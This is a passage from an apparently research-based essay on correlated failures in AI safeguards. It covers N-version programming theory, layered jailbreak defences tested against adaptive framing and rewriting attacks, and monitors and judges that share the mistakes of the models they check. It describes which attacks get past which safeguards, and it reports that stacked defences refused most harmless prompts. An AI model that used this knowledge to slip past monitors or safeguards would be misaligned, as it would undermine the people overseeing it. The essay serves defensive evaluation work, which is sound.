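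Littlewood and Strigini (2004) note in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security* that voting is comparatively rare in security. It suits decisions about trust in which an attacker is unlikely to control most of the voters, and a designer can require a larger majority. If all three models had to approve an action, wrongful approvals would be rarer, but a single mistaken objection would block a legitimate action.

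### Twenty-seven programs for one job

Software engineers studied this problem long before language models existed. In N-version programming, proposed in 1978, separate teams write programs to the same specification, and the system compares their outputs or takes a majority vote. The Airbus A310 used two programs to control its slats and flaps, and disconnected the system if they disagreed. A Swedish railway system turned its signals red when its two programs gave different results. Reliability calculations for such systems assumed that separately written programs fail independently.

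*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students weren't allowed to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass 200 tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random cases and checked the results against a program they trusted.

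The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and the worst was right 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the million cases. If they had failed independently at the same individual rates, this would have happened on only about 127. Eight programs failed at once on two of the cases.

Some of the programmers had made the same mistake. One task was to check whether three points lie on a straight line, which programmers could do by measuring the angle at one of the points. The points are in line if the angle is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot one of the two possibilities. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times. The first program also failed in all 37 cases where the second did, so the failures were nested, like those of models A and C in the first section.

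Diversity still helped. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reports that majority votes among three of the programs were about ten times as reliable as single programs on average. But some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single programs, so the average is a poor guide to the reliability of any particular group.

The main obstacle to N-version programming used to be the cost of writing several programs. Language models have removed much of that cost, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) describes renewed experiments with the method.

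### Why separate work leads to shared failures

Eckhardt and Lee explained in 1985 that independently written programs can fail on the same inputs because some inputs are harder than others. They defined an input's difficulty as the probability that it causes a failure in a program chosen at random from all those that developers might have written.

Two models can fail together more often than their separate failure rates suggest, because some prompts are harder than others for models in general. Suppose 90 out of 100 prompts never break any model, and each of the other ten breaks half of all the models that developers might train. An average model then fails on 5% of the prompts. If two such models fail independently on each of the ten hard prompts, both fail on an average of a quarter of them, or 2.5% of all prompts. Multiplying the two 5% failure rates would give only 0.25%. The models'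 failures have a correlation of 0.47 across the 100 prompts, solely because the same ten prompts are hard for both.

In general, for two models developed separately in the same way,

share that breaks both = (average difficulty)² + variance of difficulty.

The variance is zero only if every prompt is equally hard. Jailbreak requests and templates differ greatly in how well they work across models, so different models are very unlikely to fail independently.

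*Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, which Littlewood and Miller published in 1989, extends the theory to programs developed by different methods, where an input can be hard for one method and easy for another. The joint failure rate becomes the product of the two average difficulties plus their covariance, which measures whether the same inputs are hard for both methods. If inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, the covariance is negative and the programs fail together less often than independent ones would. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* adds that, even if the covariance is positive, the result cannot be worse than Eckhardt and Lee's.

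Littlewood and Strigini conclude that keeping two teams apart can at best make their failures independent, and usually won't achieve even that. Requiring the teams to work differently can do better. The best arrangement makes each layer of defence especially strong against the threats most likely to get past the others. For example, a simple filter could reject any text it can't read before the text reaches a capable model that reads ciphers.

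In Chang and colleagues' experiments, changing the safety examples altered a model's weak points more than repeating pretraining did, even when the repeat used different data. Someone who wants models with different weak points should therefore probably vary the safety training first, although this may help much less against attacks that don't resemble the safety examples.

### Seven safeguards around one model

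Developers often surround a model with several safeguards, hoping each will catch what the others miss. In August 2026, Alotaibi and Ahmed tested this in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* They put seven safeguards around Vicuna 7B, an open model from 2023 that is fairly easy to jailbreak, and repeated the tests on the more cautious Llama 2 7B Chat.

The tests used 100 harmful requests and two kinds of automated attack. The framing attack surrounds a request with sentences from a fixed pool and gradually improves the combination. The rewriting attack uses a language model that reads the target's reply and rewords the prompt. Both attacks adapt to the safeguard they face. The table shows how often each attack succeeded on Vicuna with each safeguard.

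| Safeguard | How it works | Framing attack | Rewriting attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 74% | 22% |
| Guard model | A separate model checks the prompt and the answer | 3% | 19% |
| Altered copies | Vicuna answers several misspelled copies, and the majority response wins | 65% | 19% |
| Likelihood filter | Blocks text that Vicuna finds improbable | 72% | 24% |
| Middle-layer probe | Looks for signs of harm in Vicuna's activations | 73% | 21% |
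| Early-layer probe | Does the same at an earlier layer | 75% | 21% |
| Odd-token check | Blocks unusual-looking text | 74% | 24% |
| Refusal prompt | System prompt encourages refusal | 75% | 7% |

Only the guard model greatly reduced the success of the framing attack. A safeguard's value can depend heavily on the attack. The likelihood filter blocked every prompt that ended in a string of machine-generated gibberish, but none of the 100 fluent prompts from the framing attack.

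Alotaibi and Ahmed argue that researchers use "diversity" for three quantities that need separate measurements:

- whether the same harmful requests get past two safeguards when the attacker writes a new prompt for each
- whether the same prompt gets past both safeguards
- how often an attacker succeeds against the whole stack.

The joint-failure formula applies when two safeguards receive the same prompt. It doesn't apply when an attacker writes a separate prompt for each, because one wording of a request might get past only the first safeguard and another wording only the second. It also doesn't give the success rate against a whole stack of safeguards, because some of them alter the prompt before passing it to the next.

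### The same requests

For the 15 pairs that don't include the guard model, requests that got past one safeguard tended to get past the other too, with correlations of roughly 0.5 to 0.65. The safeguards might therefore share weaknesses.

The control experiment gives a simpler explanation. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the framing attack three times against Vicuna with no safeguard, changing only the random seed. The correlation between pairs of runs averaged 0.620. Only five of the 15 pairs of safeguards had a higher correlation, by at most 0.026. That difference is far too small to distinguish from noise, since the three correlations between runs ranged from 0.564 to 0.658.

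The correlation between safeguards arises mainly because some requests are easier to get answered than others, as in Eckhardt and Lee's theory. Adjusting for how often each request succeeded on the undefended model reduced the average correlation from 0.585 to 0.171.

The safeguards still tend to fail on the same requests. The correlation is about 0.6, so an attacker who gets a request past one safeguard will probably get it past another. The experiment found no sign that any two safeguards share a weakness beyond the difficulty of the requests. But it was unlikely to find one for most of them, because a safeguard that barely affects the attack produces almost the same result as another run of the control.

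A second safeguard still helps when the correlation is 0.6. If two safeguards each let through 20% of attacks and their failures have that correlation, about 13.6% of attacks would get past both. The second safeguard would stop about a third of the attacks that got past the first, compared with four-fifths if their failures were unrelated.

### The same prompts

To see whether safeguards fail on the same prompts, the researchers tried each of the 800 prompts produced by their attacks on every safeguard. Neither the likelihood filter nor the early-layer probe blocked any of them, so Vicuna gave the same answers it would have given without these safeguards. This is why the two had a correlation of 1, which doesn't show that they share exactly the same weaknesses.

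Two other safeguards blocked only 7 and 30 of the 800 prompts, while the guard model blocked 786. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore recommend always including the undefended model in such a comparison. If a safeguard's results match those of the undefended model, its correlation with other safeguards is not evidence of how it works.

### The whole stack

The framing attack succeeded 2.3% of the time against all seven safeguards together and 3.0% against the guard model alone, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The guard model provided nearly all the protection, so Alotaibi and Ahmed also tested the other six without it.

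Together, those six let through 57.3% of requests, compared with 64.7% for the best of them alone. The improvement was smaller than the researchers had predicted, since only 47.3% of requests had got past all six in separate attacks. They also attacked four pairs of safeguards, and none did better than its stronger member.

Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap between prediction and result to interactions between the safeguards. Some of the gap probably comes from their prediction method. A request can fail in one run and succeed in another by chance, and they counted it as blocked if it failed in any of the separate runs. By the joint-failure formula, two runs that each succeed 74% of the time, with a correlation of 0.620, both succeed on about 67% of requests. The method would therefore predict a drop of about seven points from adding a safeguard that does nothing. The predictions for three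 of the four pairs were between 65% and 67%, about what this effect alone would produce.

The full stack had a serious drawback for ordinary users, because it refused 83 of 100 harmless prompts written to resemble the harmful ones, while Vicuna alone refused 8. No single safeguard refused 23 of the prompts that the full stack refused, so in this case the safeguards clearly did interact. The stack also refused all but two of another 400 harmless prompts that tend to provoke refusals.

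### A second attack

The rewriting attack tried a median of 24 prompts per request, compared with 720 for the framing attack. It was less successful against the undefended model and six of the seven safeguards. The exception was the guard model, against which it succeeded 19% of the time, compared with 3% for the framing attack. This is probably because the guard recognises the framing sentences as a jailbreak, whereas the rewriting attack makes the request itself look harmless.

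The guard model may have provided very little protection against this attack, since the attack succeeded only 22% of the time with no safeguard. The comparison could understate the guard's protection, because attacks on defended models started from prompts the attacker had already tuned on the undefended model.

The refusal prompt had the opposite strengths. It did nothing against the framing attack but cut the success rate of the rewriting attack from 22% to 7%. Combining it with the guard model would follow Littlewood and Strigini's advice to choose layers that cover each other's weaknesses. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested four pairs but not this one, so how well the two would work together is unknown.

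The results for Llama 2 support only some of these findings. The framing attack succeeded 15% of the time on the undefended model, so a few requests could change the correlations greatly. The three control values ranged from 0.171 to 0.504. The six safeguards without the guard model again did worse than predicted, letting through 6.3% of requests instead of 1.3%, while the best of the six let through 5.3% on its own.

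### Attackers who adapt

The theory of redundant software assumes that inputs, such as radar echoes, arrive without regard to the programs' weaknesses. An attacker, however, can search for an input that fools two programs at once. Testing two safeguards on a fixed list of attacks may therefore reveal far fewer shared failures than an attacker could find.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) showed in *The Attacker Moves Second* that testing defences against a fixed list of attacks can be very misleading. They studied 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, most with reported attack success rates near zero. They adapted automated attacks to each defence and recruited more than 500 people to attack some of them by hand. Most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time. The researchers tested each defence separately, so their results don't show how well a combination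 would hold up.

*A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji, 2026) tests a combination of safeguards on two small models. The defence marks the user's message as data and adds a reminder of the safety rules. After the model answers, the same model rereads only the answer and withholds it if it looks harmful. An attacking model had up to ten attempts at each of 300 harmful requests.

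| Model and defence | One fixed prompt | Up to ten adaptive attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, none | 34.0% | 74.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, layered | 9.7% | 45.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, none | 21.7% | 47.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layered | 4.0% | 11.7% |

The layered defence still helped, but testing it with fixed prompts greatly overstated its strength. Most of the increase on Qwen came from the attacker having more attempts, not from learning from the replies. In a test with 100 requests, the attacker broke the layered defence on 48 when it could read the replies and on 41 when it couldn't.

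Even so, ten attempts succeeded less often than they would have if each were independent. With an independent 9.7% chance of success per attempt on the defended Qwen, at least one of ten would succeed 64% of the time, but the observed rate was 45%. For Llama, the expected rate would be 34%, and the observed rate was 12%. Some requests are probably hard on every attempt, so the variation in difficulty that makes a second safeguard less effective also makes repeated attempts less effective.

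The results also suggest that two safeguards work better together if they act at different points. On Qwen, marking the message as data lowered the success rate of the fixed prompts to 20.3%. Adding the safety reminder lowered it only to 18.3%, while adding the check on the answer lowered it to 9.7%. Bayoumi and colleagues explain that both changes to the prompt depend on the model still following an added instruction, whereas the check on the answer doesn't.

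Their other evidence for this explanation is weaker. Of the requests that the adaptive attacker got past the marking defence, 73% also got past the reminder. But the reminder failed on 60% of all requests, so the figure would have been about 60% even if the two defences failed independently. The correlation between their failures is only about 0.3.

Only 7% of the attacks that had beaten a defended Qwen worked when replayed on Llama with the same defence. The rate was this low partly because Llama is more resistant and each attack was replayed only once. The result suggests that requiring an attack to beat both models would stop most attacks written for Qwen alone. The test didn't measure how well attackers would do if they wrote prompts to beat both models.

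Like the seven-safeguard stack, this defence made the models less useful. On harmless prompts written to sound dangerous, refusals rose from 9.6% to 19.6% for Qwen and from 8.0% to 25.6% for Llama. Changing the prompt caused most of the extra refusals, although checking the answer provided more of the protection on Qwen.

### Small models as an early warning

Shared weaknesses can also help a defender. If jailbreaks written for a large model usually work on a small one too, the defender can run each prompt on the small model first and treat a harmful answer as a warning. Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues (2026) built a safeguard on this idea in *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models*.

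Two tiny models, each with fewer than 140 million parameters, were used to protect three large models with between 14 and 72 billion. A tiny model writes 20 draft answers to each prompt, and a guard model checks the drafts for harmful content. If more than 15% are unsafe, the system refuses the prompt without sending it to the large model. The user doesn't see the drafts, so their quality hardly matters.

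Even a few unsafe drafts out of 20 are a useful sign, because ordinary prompts almost never produced any. Low transfer rates therefore affect the safeguard less than they affect an attacker, since a jailbreak that produces only a few harmful answers in 20 tries is rather unreliable.

The design reduced the rate of missed attacks by an average of 32% compared with a guard that reads only the prompt. It also missed fewer attacks on average than a guard that reads the large model's finished answer, and it was much faster. It detected attacks in 0.4 to 1.4 seconds, whereas waiting for the finished answer took more than five minutes in the slowest case. It let 98% of ordinary prompts through, about the same as the other two guards.

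The benefit depended heavily on the kind of attack. Compared with the prompt-only guard, the average reduction was 57% for GCG's machine-made strings but only about 8% for AutoDAN's more readable jailbreaks. Cai and colleagues found that AutoDAN prompts transferred to the small models much less often. Prompts written for Phi-3-medium, one of the large models, hardly transferred at all when each small model gave only one answer.

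This contrasts with the earlier evidence that GCG strings transfer poorly to large models from other families. Tiny models may be so easy to break that they comply with almost any wording of a harmful request. In that case, they provide a warning mostly because they fail on nearly everything that breaks the large models, not because they share particular weak points with them. The method would then be least useful against attacks that only a capable model can understand, such as requests in a cipher.

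An attacker who knows about the safeguard could also look for prompts that break the large model while leaving the small one harmless. Cai and colleagues argue that this would be difficult because the models divide text into different tokens, which hinders optimising a prompt against both at once, but they report no test of such an attack. The difference in tokens would also mainly hinder attacks that work token by token. A person, or a language model rewriting prompts in ordinary words, could try each version on both models even if they don't share a vocabulary.

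## Can one model catch another model's failures?

One model can catch many of another's failures, but usually fewer than its own accuracy suggests, because models tend to make the same mistakes. A monitor is a model that checks another model's inputs, outputs or actions. It prevents harm only when it succeeds on an input that caused the other model to fail.

Suppose 10% of attacks break a model, and the monitor misses 5% of all attacks. If the two fail independently, the monitor catches 95% of the attacks that break the model. If their failures have a correlation of 0.4, that share falls to about 69%, according to the joint-failure formula from the last section. If every attack that the monitor misses also breaks the model, the monitor catches only half of the attacks that break it. The monitor catches 95% of all attacks in all three cases, so testing it alone can't show which case applies.

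### When agreement is evidence

Many systems treat agreement between models as a sign that an answer is right. Suppose two models each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 1.2% of the answers they agree on are wrong. With a correlation of 0.4 between their mistakes, the figure is 5.2%. If they always make the same mistakes, it is 10%, the same as with one model.

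Asking one model the same question many times comes close to that last case. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed data from 53 people on a graduate computer science course, who sampled 50 answers to each question from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models. On GPQA, the science exam mentioned earlier, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases. Its most common answer was wrong in 48% of those cases, compared with 52% of all cases, so an answer with strong agreement was barely more likely to be right. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was less consistent, but it was wrong in only 36% of its high-agreement cases.

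Models from different developers can still share failures. In an exploratory comparison, Ding found that the smaller GPT and Claude models chose the same wrong answers more often than they would by chance.

### Similarity beyond chance

Two accurate models agree on most questions because both are right. To measure similarity beyond this, *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) compares how often models agree with how often independent models of the same accuracy would.

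Observed agreement is the chance that the two models would pick the same option if each chose at random according to the probabilities it gives the options. Let *a* and *b* be the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option. For questions with *k* options,

expected agreement = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)/(k − 1)

similarity = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected).

For example, if *a* and *b* are both 0.7 and each question has four options, independent models would agree 52% of the time. If the two models actually agree 76% of the time, their similarity is (0.76 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52), or 0.5. Independent models would score 0. Unlike a correlation between errors, the measure counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

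Goel and colleagues measured how similar 130 models' mistakes were on two collections of multiple-choice questions, MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with other developers' models in the same group. The more capable models made more similar mistakes. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so the researchers doubt that question difficulty explains the trend.

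Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found the same trend with a simpler measure, how often two models choose the same answer when both are wrong. They used the models' published answers from two leaderboards, Stanford's HELM and one run by Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models.

| | HELM | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 71 | 349 |
| Questions | 14,042 | 12,032 |
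| Same answer when both are wrong | 60% | 42% |
| Same answer if models picked wrong options at random | 33% | 13% |
| Increase if both models have the same developer | 2 points | 7 points |
| Increase if both models are well above average in accuracy | 14 points | 5 points |

The last two rows come from a regression that estimates each effect while holding the other constant. "Well above average" means one standard deviation above the mean. Sharing a developer made errors more alike on both leaderboards, but on HELM high accuracy had a much larger effect. On Hugging Face, sharing a base architecture added another 8 points.

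In a third test, 20 models scored how well résumés matched job descriptions. The models' differences from human ratings were also strongly correlated, again more so for accurate models. The effect of sharing a developer was too small to distinguish from noise.

Some of this agreement may have causes other than a shared flaw. Some wrong options are usually more tempting than others, so people would converge on them too. Kim and colleagues note that accurate models may prefer wrong answers that are closer to the truth. If the answer key is wrong, the best models will appear to share a mistake when they all chose the right answer, which would make accurate models' errors look more alike in both studies.

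A developer's name also doesn't reliably show where a model came from. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same answer on 99.9% of the HELM questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the two.

### Judges that share the mistakes

Shared mistakes distort the results when one model grades another. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for marking others. The judge overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own, and understated the accuracy of stronger models, because it rejected correct answers that differed from its own. A monitor that is less capable than the model it checks may therefore miss errors and raise false alarms.

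Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark written answers from 39 models without an answer key. One of the judges, Qwen2.5 72B, accepted 71% of the answers from its smaller relative, Qwen2.5 7B, and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, even though the smaller Qwen had scored lower on the multiple-choice version of the questions (41%, compared with 51% for Llama).

The preference extended beyond judges' own families. All nine judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, and the correlation between similarity and marks ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 after controlling for each model's accuracy. A judge from another developer therefore isn't necessarily neutral. The evidence is correlational, because nobody has a way to make a model less similar to another without also changing its abilities.

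### A monitor from another family

If models within a family make more similar mistakes, choosing a monitor from a different family should help. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) tested a simplified version of this idea in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*. They had two models separately judge whether the same claims were true and counted how often both accepted a false one, which they call false agreement. A system that raises an alarm only when its models disagree would miss every such case.

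The study covered 15 open models from five families, with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters, and five datasets of claims about subjects such as general facts, common misconceptions and film reviews. The researchers took each model's verdict in two ways. They asked the model whether the claim was true and measured the probability it gave to answering "yes", and they used a probe, a simple classifier fitted to the model's activations to separate true claims from false ones. They tried both mass-mean probes, which compare the average activations for true and false claims, and logistic probes, which fit a boundary between the two sets of activations.

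| Probe | Models compared | Error correlation | Both accept a false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass-mean | Same family | 0.36 | 9.8% |
| Mass-mean | Different families | 0.26 | 8.9% |
| Logistic | Same family | 0.42 | 8.4% |
| Logistic | Different families | 0.35 | 8.9% |

Choosing a model from another family reliably lowered the correlation between errors, but it barely changed how often both models accepted a false claim (false agreement). With the logistic probes, false agreement was slightly higher for pairs from different families than for pairs from the same family. False agreement varied far more between individual pairs, from 0.5% to 29%.

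### Why accuracy mattered more

In the joint-failure formula, a monitor from a different family can reduce false agreement due to correlated errors, but a less accurate monitor increases false agreement due to coincidence.

Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims, and their errors have a correlation of 0.36. Then 9.8% of false claims get past both. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces that to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but lowering both error rates to 15% reduces it to 6.8%. If the monitor from another family accepted 26% of false claims instead of 20%, the benefit of its lower correlation would disappear.

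Two of the five model families in the study by Gorbett and colleagues had only one model each, so those two models appeared only in cross-family pairs. They were also less accurate than average. When Gorbett and colleagues left them out, false agreement with logistic probes was 8.4% both within and across families. With mass-mean probes, the gap of about one point between within-family and cross-family pairs remained, but it was no longer statistically clear among models of similar size.

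Comparing probes with the models' own answers also shows that accuracy matters. After the researchers adjusted the answers to accept the same share of claims as the mass-mean probes, using probes instead lowered false agreement from 13.3% to 9.1%. Almost all of the improvement was in coincidental agreement, which fell from 9.3% to 5.4%, while agreement due to correlation fell only from 4.0% to 3.7%. The probes had an advantage because they were trained on labelled claims, so this doesn't show that activations are inherently a better source than answers.

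Even so, disagreement between two probes revealed only about 40% of the more accurate probe's errors. The comparison of model families also used probes. Deployed monitors usually give their verdicts in text, so model family might affect them differently.

### Pairs of opposite claims

Measuring shared errors normally requires knowing which claims are false. Gorbett and colleagues detected some shared errors without that knowledge by using pairs of claims of which exactly one is true, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one, so two models that each accept both have accepted the same false claim.

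Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in ten of them. In six of those ten, both also accept the true claim, and these contradictions prove that the models share an error on at least 6% of the pairs. In the other four, at least one model rejects the true claim, so the verdicts alone don't prove a shared error.

The method worked best on models that said yes too readily, because they often contradicted themselves. After the researchers corrected for this tendency, the method revealed between 30% and 78% of the false agreement in the models' answers, depending on the dataset. For the probes, the range was 5% to 77%. The method is weakest for consistent models, which may be just as firm when they get both claims in a pair wrong as when they get both right. It also fails if the two claims aren't opposites.

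A detector trained to find false claims that both probes had accepted worked well on familiar datasets, with an AUROC of 0.82 for mass-mean probes, but this fell to about 0.65 on new datasets. Using both models' activations worked no better than using only the better model's. A probe trained simply to recognise truth did better than the detector, so accuracy again helped more than adding a second model.

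### Checking another model's work

A study of worked solutions gives more reason to choose a monitor from another family. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 models on nine sets of problems, including mathematics, logic puzzles and factual questions. One model wrote a solution and another judged whether it was correct. The researchers measured the benefit of checking as the share of accepted solutions that were correct minus the share of all solutions that were correct. If 60% of a model's solutions are correct but 75% of those accepted are, the benefit is 15 percentage points. This difference estimates how much accuracy would improve if the first model kept trying until the second model accepted a solution.

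Models gained least from checking their own solutions, more from a check by another model in the same family, and most from a check by a model in a different family. Models were also more likely to accept a wrong solution if it resembled what they would have written. Training models to reason made them better at checking other families' solutions but worse at checking their own, possibly because they had already checked their own while writing them. Qwen3 models did this in 96% of their solutions, compared with 1% to 2% for the older Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models.

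This seems to conflict with the small effect of family on false agreement, but the tasks differ. A checker that reads a full solution can be misled by reasoning like its own, while a short claim contains no reasoning. Family may therefore matter more when a monitor reads the work of the model it is monitoring. The size of the advantage is uncertain because the comparisons involved different solution writers. For a strong checker, most models from other families were weaker, and weaker writers leave more mistakes to catch.

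Checking helped most in mathematics and logic puzzles. A Sudoku solution is much easier to check than to find, but checking a fact usually requires knowing it.

### Nine judges, about two votes

A panel of judges can outperform a single judge only if its members make different mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main test, the models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The most common choice among 100 human annotators counted as the correct answer.

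If *n* judges' errors have an average correlation of *r*, the number of independent votes they are worth is

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

The nine judges had an average correlation of 0.391, so they were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent votes. With the same correlation, an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6. The next table adds results from three other tests: a similar sentence task, a choice between two explanations, and a choice between two chatbot responses. The last column shows how accurate a majority vote would be if the judges' errors were independent.

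| Test | Effective votes | Panel | Best judge | Panel if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| Explanations (AlphaNLI) | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| Responses (RewardBench) | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The panel beat its best judge only in the first test, by a negligible 0.2 points. But finding the best judge requires labelled data. When nobody knows which judge is best, a panel can still be a reasonable choice, since on the main test it beat the judges' average accuracy of 67.5%.

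Agreement among all nine judges was weaker evidence of a correct answer than it would have been if the judges had made errors independently. All nine gave the same answer on 319 of the 1,000 pairs, and 29 of those answers (9.1%) were wrong. With independent errors, about 0.02% of unanimous answers would have been wrong. Weighting the judges by accuracy, or combining their votes with a standard statistical method, closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and a panel of independent judges.

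Choosing judges from different families also did little to help here. The average error correlation was about 0.44 for pairs of judges from the same family and 0.39 for pairs from different families. The three most correlated pairs each combined judges from different families, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Keeping only the best judge from each family reduced the panel from nine judges to seven and its effective votes from 2.18 to 1.93.

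Part of the shared error may come from ambiguous sentences, since annotators often disagreed about them. The models may share a reasonable reading that most annotators rejected. But the panel was still worth only 2.67 independent votes on pairs where at least 80% of annotators agreed, so ambiguity doesn't explain all of the shared error. Kohli estimates that groups of ten human annotators are worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes, assuming that annotators are interchangeable, which may overstate their independence.

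### When every model is wrong

Voting on or choosing among several models' answers can't produce a correct answer if all the models are wrong. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured how often this happens with 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 were wrong on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. Voting on or choosing among their answers could therefore score at most 94.8%, compared with 83.6% for the best single model.

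The correlations between pairs of models were a misleading guide to this limit. A standard statistical model fitted to them predicted that all 67 models would fail together on only 2.1% of problems. Chen also proved that pairwise correlations can't determine how often three or more models all fail together, just as they can't determine how often a majority is wrong. The exact rate is uncertain because the count of 17 is small and a faulty answer key or grading program could make every model appear wrong. Chen had to regrade the answers after an earlier program misread wordy ones.

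The format of a question affects how often all the models fail. For each of the 130 multiple-choice science questions that Chen examined, at least one model chose the right answer. When the models had to write their own answers to 79 of those questions, they all failed on ten. With only four options, at least one of many models is likely to be right by luck. Studies based on multiple-choice tests may therefore understate how often models fail together in ordinary use.

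Combining models rarely came close to the limit. Across 455 groups of three models, a majority vote was on average 10 percentage points less accurate than the group's best member on hard questions, because two weaker models could outvote a stronger one. But among models of similar accuracy, combining different models was about 3 points more accurate than combining repeated answers from the best one.

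The limit on voting doesn't apply directly to monitors, because a monitor can block an answer without supplying a better one. It may be able to recognise a wrong solution, to a Sudoku puzzle for example, even if it can't produce the right one.

### Ordinary mistakes and failures under attack

These studies measured shared mistakes on exam questions, factual claims and comparisons of text. None of them included attacks on the models, so their correlations can't predict how often an attack will defeat both a model and its monitor.

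Two models might fail together less often on adversarial inputs than on ordinary questions, because models that lack the same fact may have had different safety training. Their tasks also differ. The monitored model must decide whether to carry out a request, while the monitor decides whether the request is harmful, so a prompt that gets the model to comply may still be flagged. But the transfer results show that many attacks work on several models, and attackers can search for inputs that exploit weaknesses ordinary questions rarely expose. They can also target the monitor itself.

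To test whether a monitor from a different family catches more of a model's failures, researchers would have to collect attacks that had broken the model and measure how many each monitor missed. They would need to compare monitors of similar accuracy from the model's own family and from other families. A monitor's score on all attacks isn't enough, because it includes attacks that the model would have resisted anyway.

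*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) gives direct evidence that a judge's accuracy on ordinary text doesn't carry over to text produced under attack. It compared four safety judges' verdicts with 6,642 human labels on responses from four open models facing five kinds of attack. Earlier tests had found that such judges agreed closely with people, but on a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, these four did only slightly better than chance on average.

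The judges also tended to fail on the same responses. One was right 59% of the time overall, but only 30% of the time when the other three were all wrong. On several kinds of request, the judges almost unanimously contradicted the human labels. Averaging their scores didn't solve the problem.

Many of the errors were false alarms, in which a judge counted a harmless response as a successful attack. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest once the researchers corrected for this. In a monitor, the same fault would block legitimate work rather than let attacks through.

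The results probably make the judges look worse than they would on all responses. People labelled only responses that another automatic judge had already called harmful, so the sample contained unusually many harmless responses that can fool a judge.

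## When can one model be called safer than another?

Calling one model safer than another can mean that fewer attacks succeeded on it in a particular test, that it better resists every relevant kind of attack, or that it will cause less harm in use. A test result directly supports only the first claim, but people often quote it as evidence that the model will cause less harm.

### Two models and two kinds of attack

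Suppose 2% of injections and 20% of jailbreaks succeed against model A, while 8% of injections and 10% of jailbreaks succeed against model B. A does better on an injection test and B does better on a jailbreak test, so neither is safer against every kind of attack.

Which model has the lower average depends on the mix of attacks. If *w* is the share of attacks that are jailbreaks, then in percentage points

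A's average = 2(1 − w) + 20w = 2 + 18w

B's average = 8(1 − w) + 10w = 8 + 2w.

The two averages are equal when *w* is 6/16, or 37.5%, and A's is lower only when jailbreaks make up less than that. A tester who used equal numbers of jailbreaks and injections would rank B first, with 9% against A's 11%. A tester who used three injections for every jailbreak would rank A first, with 6.5% against B's 8.5%.

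In real use, the mix of attacks depends on the product. The table shows how many of 1,000 attacks would succeed on each model in two imaginary products.

| Product | Injections | Jailbreaks | Successes on A | Successes on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email assistant for staff | 900 | 100 | 38 | 82 |
| Public chatbot | 100 | 900 | 182 | 98 |

Successful attacks also differ in how much harm they do. In the public chatbot, B lets through 90 fewer jailbreaks than A but six more injections. If a successful injection does more than 15 times as much harm as a successful jailbreak, A causes less harm there too.

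Expected harm is the number of attempts times the success rate times the average harm per success, added up over all kinds of attack. Red-team testing, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses, usually measures only the success rate. Outsiders can't easily estimate the number of attempts, and Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, knows of no large public collection of real attack traffic.

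If A had the lower rate for both injections and jailbreaks, it would have the lower average for any mix of the two. But each category has to be narrow enough that the mix of attacks within it doesn't change which model does better. Claude 3.7 Sonnet resisted most jailbreak methods better than GPT-3.5 Turbo but was more vulnerable to ciphers, so the order would reverse if most attackers used ciphers. The setting matters too, since Dziemian and colleagues found that success rates varied with the kind of agent under attack.

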